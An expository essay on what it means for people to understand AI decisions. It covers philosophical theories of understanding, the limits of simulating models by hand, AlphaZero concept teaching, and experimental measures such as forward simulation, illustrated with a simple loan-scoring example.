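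His verdict on the broker is clear from another example. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of this story, but they do not understand how the canyon formed, because the story is wrong. Strevens accepts that they do understand it in a narrow sense of the word, but thinks people almost never use the word that way. The broker understands the bank's decisions only in this narrow sense.

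In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa focuses on what makes one person's understanding better than another's. Under his Nexus Principle, other things being equal, people understand an event better the more completely they grasp its correct explanations and the relations between them. A correct explanation must, among other conditions, cite something that made a difference to the outcome, which excludes the broker's theory about age. The relations matter because two factors can each lead to an outcome separately, or one can work through the other, and a person who cannot tell which is the case understands less. The two versions of the bank's fraud check differ in this way, and even a clerk who had memorised every decision could not tell which one the bank was using.

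Khalifa also explains why the same person can seem to understand in one place and not in another. He knows that pressing the pedal makes his car move, which is enough for driving in Vermont, but he would need to know more in a repair shop. Similarly, knowing that one more year in her job would have been enough may serve A well when she plans her next application, but an auditor looking for discrimination would need to know much more.

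### Being right by luck

These philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has to be a kind of knowledge. In an example that Grimm adapts from Jonathan Kvanvig, a reader happens to pick the only accurate history book in a room full of falsified ones. The reader learns from it that the Comanches dominated the southern plains in the eighteenth century because of their superior horsemanship. Kvanvig thinks the reader can understand this even though the belief is too lucky to count as knowledge. Pritchard disagrees. Strevens leans towards Kvanvig's view because he thinks knowledge requires a belief to be secure while grasp requires it to be clear, though he admits that he does not defend this opinion.

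If the bank's helpline staff invented plausible formulas for callers and A happened to hear the right one, she could answer every question about her refusal, and no test of her predictions would distinguish her from someone who had read the bank's own documents. But she would have no good reason to rely on what she had heard. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, set this debate aside and treat any differences between knowledge and understanding as "marginal at best". That is convenient for designing explanations, but it would not help A decide whether to believe the helpline.

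### Useful falsehoods

Many scientific models are false when read literally, which is a problem for the view that understanding requires a correct explanation. Physicists describe gases as if their molecules exerted no forces on one another at a distance, and economists describe people as perfectly rational. Catherine Elgin has argued that understanding need not rest entirely on truths, because such falsehoods can contribute to it.

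Strevens agrees that scientists gain understanding from these models but denies that the falsehood provides it. He interprets setting the long-range forces to zero as a claim that those forces make no difference to Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume. That claim is true. An economic model that assumes perfect rationality is correct only if people's irrationality makes no difference to the result, and he notes that this is often far from obvious.

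His reading gives a way to test simplified explanations of AI decisions. Applicant C earns €40,000, has missed eight payments and has spent two years in his job, so his score is 12 − 16 + 2 = −2. Even with the maximum points for income and time in a job, he would score only 15 − 16 + 10 = 9. With two missed payments, he would have scored 10 and got the loan. If the bank told him that it looks only at missed payments, that would be false, but he would be right if he took it to mean that nothing else made a difference to his refusal. The same statement would badly mislead Applicant A, because one more year in her job would have got her the loan.

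Even C's understanding would be limited. With three missed payments and his present income, he would score 8 and the bank would refuse him, but with an income of €50,000 he would score 11 and get the loan. Someone who believed that only missed payments counted would get one of these cases wrong. A simplification can therefore help a person understand one decision but leave them with false beliefs about the model.

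Philosophers of AI disagree about whether people need such simplifications because no proper explanation exists or because the proper one is too complicated. According to Erasmus and colleagues, Andrés Páez argues that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible, but that people can understand these systems through other means, such as simpler models of how a network works and post-hoc accounts of single decisions. Buschmeier and colleagues also cite Páez for the view that understanding is not always factual. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the full calculation is itself a traditional explanation. For a network that rates breast density in mammograms, this explanation would list every weight and connection and the numbers that encode the image.

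This dispute is partly about what to call an explanation, and both sides accept that people will need something simpler than the full calculation. The more practical question is which simplifications are correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network has no single true division into parts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal activity into recognisable features, and the number of features they find depends on how they set up the tool. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies molecules, and neither has the only correct description. They would judge a description of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, a coarse description can be correct, but the broker's theory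 about age would fail if someone tested it by changing only an applicant's age.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) first defines an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. After working through the requirements for explainable systems, it proposes adding the quality of the explanation, including its correctness, to the definition. The addition matters if a person could otherwise count as understanding something while confidently believing a wrong account of it.

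Emily Sullivan argues instead that the obstacle to understanding is often missing evidence linking a model to the world. This is persuasive when the aim is to learn about the world from the model. The loan formula is easy to follow, but a banker who has mastered it may still not understand why people default, because the formula doesn't show whether missed payments lead to default or merely accompany it. More evidence about borrowers would help the banker, but not A, who wants to understand what the model did with her application. For A, complexity is an obstacle, as Erasmus and colleagues maintain. If the formula had a million terms, she would not know which of them had counted against her, even with excellent evidence that they predicted default.

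### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith and colleagues try to make the idea of understanding usable without settling these disputes. They propose that researchers describe understanding an AI system as having one or more of six kinds of ability. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the abilities apply equally to the loan model.

| Ability | What it involves | With the loan model |
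|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | Reading "9" in a letter as a score just below the pass mark |
| Assessing | Judging when an output or some other part of the system's behaviour is inadequate | Noticing that the bank has counted a payment made on time as missed |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | Saying whether the bank will lend to a neighbour |
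| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to achieve a goal | Waiting a year before applying again, or changing a weight |
| Explaining | Giving causes, or describing the parts and how they interact | Pointing to the missed payments, or setting out the whole formula |
| Designing | Specifying parts and an arrangement that meet given requirements | Building a loan model that meets a standard of fairness |

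Abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, though Speith and colleagues place intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is not strict. An engineer may be able to fully explain an output but be unable to assess it because they don't know enough about lending.

People need different abilities for different purposes. In the hiring example, April, an applicant, suspects discrimination, so she must be able to assess whether a protected characteristic such as her sex influenced her rejection. Sam, an auditor who wants to know whether the whole system is fair, must also be able to predict whether it will keep treating groups fairly. Neither needs to be able to design a hiring system.

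Under this scheme, the broker can predict, because Speith and colleagues accept that a person can learn to do so from inputs and outputs alone, without knowing any causes. Intervening usually requires knowing which variables to change, and the broker does not know that. But a single test might not reveal the broker's ignorance. If the broker advised A to wait until she was older, the advice would work, because she would also have spent another year in her job.

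Some philosophers doubt that abilities are the right thing to look for. Maya Krishnan objects that the abilities people associate with interpretability are more plausibly results of it than what it consists in, and Speith and colleagues consider the same objection to their account of understanding. A person may understand something but lack the words to explain it. Strevens discusses an example from Peter Lipton, in which someone plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but cannot explain it in words. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but they reply that abilities are what people often need in practice. For example, a manager who has to justify a rejection to April must be able to put the reasons into words.

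The opposite worry is that people can appear to have an ability without understanding anything, since they may parrot an explanation or guess correctly when there are only two possible outputs. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting is not explaining and lucky guessing is not predicting. They recommend asking people to rephrase an explanation and to make predictions across a range of altered cases. They reject self-reports because these cannot separate the feeling of understanding from the ability. This answer works for the broker if the altered cases are well chosen, but less well for the clerk with all 858 decisions, who would pass any prediction test and fail only when asked to explain.

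A person can also replicate a transparent process without understanding it, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder (2021)* points out. Applicant A could get 9 by following written instructions to multiply one number by three, subtract twice another and add a third, without knowing what any of the numbers meant.

Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding differently, into comprehension (knowing that) and enabledness (knowing how), each of which can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the lyrics of a counting song about 99 bottles. Someone with deep comprehension may notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, and someone with deep enabledness can rewrite the program to fix the "1 bottles" error.

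Neither scheme sets how much of an ability a person needs to count as understanding a decision. Speith and colleagues say that, other things being equal, more of an ability means more understanding, but they do not say how to compare an applicant who can intervene but not explain with an engineer who can explain but not assess. They also leave to further research which experiments best measure each ability and which abilities people need for particular goals.

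## How much of a model can a person follow unaided?

The most direct way to understand a decision is to repeat the calculation that led to it. Applicant A can do this for her refusal in six steps: three multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a comparison with the pass mark. The loan model is therefore simulatable in Lipton's sense, since she can go through every calculation in "reasonable" time.

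Simulatability is the only one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency that depends directly on the length of the calculation. Decomposability depends on whether the model's parts have plain meanings, as when one branch of a medical model covers all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, and Lipton noted in 2016 that deep neural networks lacked the guarantees that mathematicians can give for linear models. Such a guarantee might reassure a bank that retrains its model every month, but it would not help Applicant A follow the calculation behind her refusal.

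### Size and work

Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a decision tree in which every applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether they earn more than €40,000. The tree has one question at the top, two on the next level, four on the level below that, and so on. In total it has

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2^10 − 1 = 1,023

questions, or decision points, but any one applicant meets only ten of them. A tree of depth 20 would have 1,048,575 decision points, and an applicant would meet 20. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two types, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for one decision.

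Someone who wants to check a single decision cares mostly about how much work it takes to trace. Applicant A could go through her ten answers in about a minute, and she could test any change to her application by going down the tree again. But the tree's size also matters if she wants to find the easiest way to get the loan, because she might have to look through most of the tree. If the top question is about income, for example, a different answer would send her into the other half, which has 511 decision points she has not seen.

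In a linear model, the work of calculating a decision grows with the model's size because every decision uses every weight. With 300 features, the bank's formula would need 300 multiplications, 299 additions and one comparison, which would take a person ten minutes at one step a second.

Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. One auditor might allow a minute per decision and another a 40-hour week, which is a factor of 2,400. He adds that a small neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree or a long list of rules. For example, a network that feeds A's three facts into four intermediate units and combines those into one score needs only 21 numbers and about 37 steps. It is much smaller than the tree, although each decision takes more work. But the four intermediate values would probably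 have no plain meaning, so A could follow every step and still not understand the result. Researchers have tested in experiments how far people have the same difficulty with rules and linear models that they can see in full.

### The human window

In *The Creative Computer* (1984), Michie and Johnston argued that people can follow only a narrow range of programs, which they called the "human window". Their main example is a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977. It played the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had worked backwards through all of the roughly four million possible positions and stored the best move for each in a table.

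With best play, the side with the queen wins this endgame from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can normally win it against anyone. Thompson invited two International Masters at the conference, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play that side against the program. Every position they faced was winning, but they could not win even after many attempts.

The program's defence looked bizarre to Berliner and Day because it repeatedly separated the king and rook. Players learn never to do this in this endgame, because the rook seems to need the king's protection from the queen. When Berliner and Day asked about the strategy, the answer was always "It's in the table", since Thompson couldn't explain it and the program had no way to.

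Like Thompson's table, the bank clerk who has memorised the decisions on all 858 possible applications can give the right answer for any altered case, but nothing that would help a person work it out alone. A chess master would want to hear something like "White has to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board". Michie and Johnston compare such tables to writing as Socrates describes it in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where he complains that written words only repeat themselves when you ask what they mean.

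Programs at the other extreme store little and calculate a great deal. Thompson's chess program Belle examined a tree of several million possible future positions before each move, and could beat 499 out of 500 players. Printing the whole tree could explain a move, but nobody could take it in. Michie and Johnston also say that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them.

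The two extremes match Lipton's two measures fairly well. Thompson's table is huge but needs only one look-up per move, while a search program can be short but needs millions of steps. If we judged by the number of steps alone, the table would be one of the most transparent chess programs ever written. Having few steps is therefore not enough for understanding if those steps contain no reasons.

Some programs fall between these extremes, with memory and processing on a human scale. Michie and Johnston estimate that people can take in about 30 bits of information a second (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and make about 18 mental discriminations a second. They also estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and need about two seconds to retrieve something from long-term memory. They put the error in these figures at around 50 per cent. The loan model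 just about fits in short-term memory, since A's three facts, the three weights and the pass mark make seven items. Each further feature would add two more.

Michie and Johnston saw no harm in opaque programs for simpler tasks, such as scheduling jobs. For more complex or responsible tasks, they wanted designers to build the program itself within the human window, even if it performed less well. They thought a friendly interface would not be enough, and compared adding one to giving out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth blocks the view.

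In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of the human window to a 1982 paper by Michie and draw a less strict requirement from his later work. A system may use any internal representation, provided that what it communicates to people falls within the window. A large neural network could meet only this less strict requirement.

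### The scale of a large network

A language model produces text one word fragment at a time. If the network is dense, it uses all its weights for every fragment, and each weight takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. For a dense network with 100 billion weights, one fragment therefore takes about

2 × 100,000,000,000 = 2 × 10^11 operations.

A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 6,300 years to work through the model's computation for one fragment of a reply. A short reply of a hundred fragments would take 630,000 years.

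| Model | Size | Steps for one decision | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 3 weights and a pass mark | 6 | 6 seconds |
| Full decision tree of depth 10 | 1,023 decision points | 10 | 10 seconds |
| Small network with four intermediate units | 21 numbers | 37 | 37 seconds |
| Linear model with 300 features | 300 weights and a pass mark | 600 | 10 minutes |
| Thompson's chess table | 4 million positions | 1 look-up | 1 second |
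| Dense network with 100 billion weights | 100 billion weights | 2 × 10^11 per word fragment | 6,300 years |

Even at 18 operations a second, Michie and Johnston's figure for mental discriminations, one fragment would take about 350 years. If each weight takes up 16 bits, reading all the weights once at 30 bits a second would take about 1,700 years. These estimates of human capacity are over forty years old, but even if they were ten times too low, no one could follow the whole network unaided.

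Michie and Johnston described a trade-off in which a program needs either a large memory or a lot of processing, but a large network needs both. Like Thompson's table, it provides too few reasons, and like Belle's, its full calculation is too long for a person to absorb.

### What counts as a tool?

The figure of 6,300 years is for a person working by hand. A computer does the same calculation in a fraction of a second, so how much a person can follow depends on which tools we allow. Scorzato objected that definitions of interpretability make every network perfectly interpretable if a copy of the network counts as a tool. But forbidding all tools would be too strict, because many people need a pencil for quite simple sums.

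In *Where is the understanding?*, Toon starts with the example of multiplying 567 by 843. Most people cannot do this in their heads, but they can with pen and paper, because writing the numbers in columns breaks the problem into small ones, such as 3 × 7, and keeps the results in order. Some philosophers conclude that the pen and paper are part of the thinking. Toon extends this to understanding, which he says is often a state that "criss-crosses brain, body and world".

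He draws on an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as a person with a good memory believes it before recalling it.

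Toon accepts that the example does not settle the matter for understanding, which takes more than stored facts. He imagines an aeronautical engineer, Barbara, who can say what would happen to a plane if its wings were flat or if it were in a vacuum. It would be odd to say that she didn't understand flight just because she needed a diagram to work out her answers.

The opposite view is at least as old as the *Phaedrus*. Michie and Johnston retell its story of the god Thoth, who presents his invention of writing to King Thamus. Thamus replies that people will come to rely on external marks and stop using their memories, and Socrates agrees that wisdom has to be in the mind. Taken strictly, this view would mean that nobody could understand a decision tree they had to read from a page.

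Banning every tool seems too strict, but Thompson's table shows that some have to be ruled out. If Berliner had been allowed to keep a similar table of moves for the queen's side next to the board, he could have won every game and said at once what to play in any other position. He still would not have known why the moves worked. A pencil stores results that a person has worked out, and a calculator does a multiplication that a person has chosen to do, but a table of answers or a copy of the model leaves the person with nothing to work out. A sensible rule would allow a tool if its user still has to know which step comes next and what the result means. Under that rule, an auditor could use a spreadsheet to help follow a linear model with 300 features, provided the auditor knew what each column was for.

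In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

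If eight billion people divided up the 2 × 10^11 operations for one word fragment, each would do 25, and they could finish in under a minute if they did not have to wait for one another's results. But none of them would understand why the network had produced that fragment. Humphreys distinguishes this problem from the ordinary division of labour in science, where no single person understands a whole project because different groups work on different parts of it.

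Humphreys's definition leaves open which elements are relevant. He says that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential, while another finds it too trivial to mention. If the individual multiplications in a network are trivial in this sense, a person could ignore nearly all of them. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the water's turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. So even a person with 6,300 years to spare would probably need a higher-level description to understand the result. Researchers build instruments to provide one, including programs that translate a network's internal activity into text. Such an instrument describes the computation as well as speeding up the arithmetic, so its user has to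 worry about whether the description is right.

Humphreys attributes opacity to the limits of the people involved. Alvarado (2021) replies in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity, particularly in computer simulations and machine learning, does not arise from those limits. If that is correct, better training or more powerful tools may not remove it. On either account, though, A cannot follow a large network.

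### Teaching grandmasters with examples from AlphaZero

People who cannot follow a model's calculation may still be able to learn some of what it has learned. Baskar and colleagues describe a standard for this that Michie proposed in 1988. A "weak" machine learning system only improves its own performance. A "strong" one must also communicate what it has learned in a form people can understand, and an "ultra-strong" one must teach people well enough that they perform better themselves.

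Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to do this at the highest level of chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Before each move, it explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activity along the chosen continuation with its activity along rejected ones. They defined a concept as a list of numbers, v, and looked for the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that

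v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t.

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity at step t of the chosen continuation, z⁻(t) is its activity at the same step of a rejected one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. The inequality means the concept is at least as strongly present in the chosen continuation as in the rejected one at every step. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small sets most of the numbers in v to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

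The researchers then discarded most of the concepts they had found. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did, which left fewer than one in fifty of the original concepts.

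The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

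| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen and come out better. Without that weakness, White would be lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster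 called AlphaZero's move "useful" but one of the follow-up ideas "not natural".

The numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of eleven puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still suggestive but much less secure.

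The improvement may also have other causes. Schut and colleagues mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the lesson may have primed players to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to priming. The player with the lowest starting score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, as one would expect if luck with the puzzles played a part. Schut and colleagues compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions when they trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, but they reported no such comparison for the grandmasters. It would have helped to distinguish learning a concept from general priming.

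Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, it is hard to say what they understood. They were looking for the best move, so they could have answered correctly through chess skill rather than insight into AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues could not fully describe the concepts either, and they admit it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. A player might recognise new cases, which Strevens would count as some degree of grasp, and still be unable to explain the idea. We also learn little from the study about the concepts that failed the filters.

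Other work on chess suggests that many of a network's concepts may be unfamiliar to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent.

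Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as evidence that players have improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used a Go program to estimate how strongly the unsettled parts of each position depended on one another. In a position with a high score, a single move could affect many areas at once. Since 2016, professionals' positions have had higher scores than their predecessors' did, and closer to those of Leela Zero, a strong Go program.

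The rise is not clean evidence that AI taught them, because it began around 2008, when much weaker programs were in use, and historical records cannot rule out other causes. It also doesn't mean that players now understand these positions as well as they need to. In balanced games, their error rate still climbs through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

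## How can a person's understanding be measured?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games may have solved the later puzzles through chess skill alone. All measures of understanding have a similar problem, because researchers can observe only what people do and report. Researchers have developed several tests, but a person can pass or fail each one for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

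### Three levels of evaluation

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), the first version of a paper on defining and testing interpretability, distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In one of these, application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work with the system. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of explanations while researchers check whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing how much the system's explanations help with how much explanations written by people would. Such studies provide the most direct evidence, but they are slow and take up highly trained people's time.

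In human-grounded evaluation, people without special training do a simplified version of the real task. This lets researchers recruit more participants for less money and control how hard the task is.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, a researcher computes a score, such as the number of features in a model or the depth of a decision tree, and treats it as a sign of interpretability without running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate after such experiments have confirmed that the measured property helps.

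Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, derived a score of this kind from people's answers. In an online survey, 334 respondents answered multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas, such as which of four numbers was closest to the output for given inputs. They also rated their confidence. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted an equation that predicts the result as a percentage:

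79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4n − 4.5c

Here s is the total number of variables, constants and operations in the formula; o is the number of operations; n is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots; and c is the number of times one of these directly follows another. The loan formula has three variables, three weights and five operations, so it scores 79.1 − 2.2 − 2.5 = 74.4. A linear model with 300 features would score about −460, which is impossible for a percentage. The survey used only small formulas, so the equation is unreliable for large ones. Even on formulas like those in the survey, its average error was 26 per cent.

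### Predicting decisions and changing them

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's decision. Someone who knows the loan formula should predict approval for an applicant who earns €20,000, has missed no payments and has spent five years in a job, because the score is 6 − 0 + 5 = 11. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's decision, even when that decision is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a program that identifies birds, therefore reports separately how often participants matched the program and how often they picked the true species.

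Write f(x) for the model's decision on input x, e for the explanation and p(x, e) for the participant's prediction. The participant is right when p(x, e) = f(x). Over N test cases,

accuracy = (number of cases in which p(x, e) = f(x)) / N.

This figure does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because people can predict some decisions without one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, subtract the accuracy that an observer reaches from the input alone:

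gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the first accuracy by the second. It calls the ratio Utility-K, where K is the number of examples participants study before the test.

Many explanations are simplified models of the AI, which complicates scoring a person's predictions. The definition in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) allows a participant's prediction to match either the AI or the simpler model that explains it. If the simpler model agrees with the AI on 90 of 100 cases, a participant who follows it perfectly will still get ten wrong when scored against the AI. A low score can therefore mean that the person misread the explanation or that the explanation was inaccurate.

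Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. The participant chooses a new input x′ and succeeds if f(x′) is the desired decision. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to change one attribute as little as possible, so that they could not succeed just by pushing a slider to the end. This version has three correct answers for Applicant A but none for Applicant B, because no single change would get him the loan.

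Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used another version because it is easier to run with many cases. The researchers choose x′, and the participant must correctly predict f(x′). But edits made by a computer can be unnatural. One edited film review in their experiment read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Hase and Bansal reply that a model will still respond to such inputs, and that they want to assess all its possible behaviour.

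### Explaining, checking and learning

The most obvious way to test whether people know a model's rule is to ask them to describe it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes, then asked them what pattern the AI used. Two independent coders agreed on how to classify 173 of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. They may have misunderstood the rule or been unable to put an abstract shape into words. Coders may also overestimate understanding, for example by accepting a brief mention of "peaks" from someone who understood little else. Virgolin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about a formula's general behaviour, such as whether its output stays within limits as one variable changes, so participants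 did not have to describe it in their own words.

Another test is whether people notice when the model is wrong. Participants see its decision and accept or reject it. Researchers have to count the correct decisions that people reject as well as the errors they catch, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. People can also do well because they know the subject, without understanding the model. An applicant can see from her bank statements that the bank counted a punctual payment as missed, even if she has no idea how much weight the model gives to missed payments.

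In *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), participants saw five images on which three image classifiers made the same decisions, so that only the explanations differed. They then picked the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers were right on 84.1, 71.6 and 56.5 per cent of test images, and a participant who guessed would pick the best one a third of the time. The test assumes that more accurate models have more reasonable explanations, for example ones that highlight the animal and not the background. The researchers acknowledge that this is not always true, and they selected images for which it was. Participants could therefore succeed by picking the classifier with the most sensible-looking explanations, which would be a poor strategy if an inaccurate model also produced sensible-looking explanations.

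Researchers can also test whether people do better on their own after studying a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of judging a homework-hint system by students' later test results. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help and later did so alone. Better performance shows that people learned something, but they may have learned about architecture rather than the AI. If the AI makes systematic mistakes, a person who understands it perfectly and copies it will do worse than someone who ignored it.

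Finally, researchers can ask people how well they understand. Hase and Bansal's participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". Baer and colleagues adapted five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which is widely used but, they note, has not been psychometrically validated. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they measure perceived understanding, which can differ greatly from demonstrated understanding.

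### A test with twenty cases

Suppose the bank tests forward simulation on 20 applicants the participants have not seen. The model approved ten and refused ten, so someone who guesses will get half right on average. Baer and colleagues used the same format, with 20 practice cases followed by 20 test cases.

One group studies past decisions without explanations and then predicts 60 per cent of the new ones correctly, or 12 out of 20 on average. Another group studies the same decisions with explanations and predicts 75 per cent correctly, or 15 out of 20. The gain is 15 percentage points, and Colin and colleagues' ratio is 75/60 = 1.25. Without the first group, the bank could compare the 75 per cent only with chance, which is 50 per cent, and it would attribute 25 points to the explanations even though 10 of them came from seeing the past decisions.

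Individual scores are much less reliable than these averages. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses on 20 cases. Counting the patterns with 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right answers gives

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021.

A guesser therefore reaches 15 or more about 2 per cent of the time. If 200 people all guessed, about four would score that high, so a few high scores in a large group are poor evidence that anyone understood the model. More test cases would help, because a guesser gets 45 or more out of 60 right only about once in 15,000 attempts.

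The larger the groups, the more we can trust the 15-point gain. Baer and colleagues planned their experiment on the assumption that scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would then be 17.3 × √(2/50), or about 3.5 points, and a 15-point gain would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With ten people in each group, the standard error would be about 7.7 points, and the same gain would be inconclusive.

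An average score also doesn't show how understanding varies between people. A group where everyone gets 15 out of 20 right has the same average as a group where half the people get all 20 right and the other half get 10 by guessing. In the first group, the explanations helped everyone a little. In the second, they worked completely for half the people and failed for the rest. Baer and colleagues found something closer to the second pattern when their explanations were fully correct.

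### False gains and hidden gains

A forward simulation test doesn't measure understanding if the explanation contains the answer. Anyone who reads "refused because of missed payments" can predict a refusal. Hase and Bansal point out that explanations from LIME, a popular feature attribution method, include the model's predicted probability, so their forward test explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Colin and colleagues also hid explanations during the test. Baer and colleagues left them visible, but designed them to show which part of a curve mattered without showing which class it indicated.

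For explanations written in ordinary language, leaks are hard to avoid. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one collection and 97 per cent in another. Their solution is to separate the cases in which an observer can name the decision from the explanation alone, calculate the gain in each group, and average the two:

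adjusted gain = ½ × (gain where the answer leaks + gain where it does not).

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak the answer and produce a gain of 30 points, while the other ten produce none. The ordinary gain is 27 points, but the adjusted gain is 15 because it gives the two groups equal weight. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the adjustment may fail when most explanations leak. If 97 out of 100 did, for example, half of the adjusted score would depend on three explanations.

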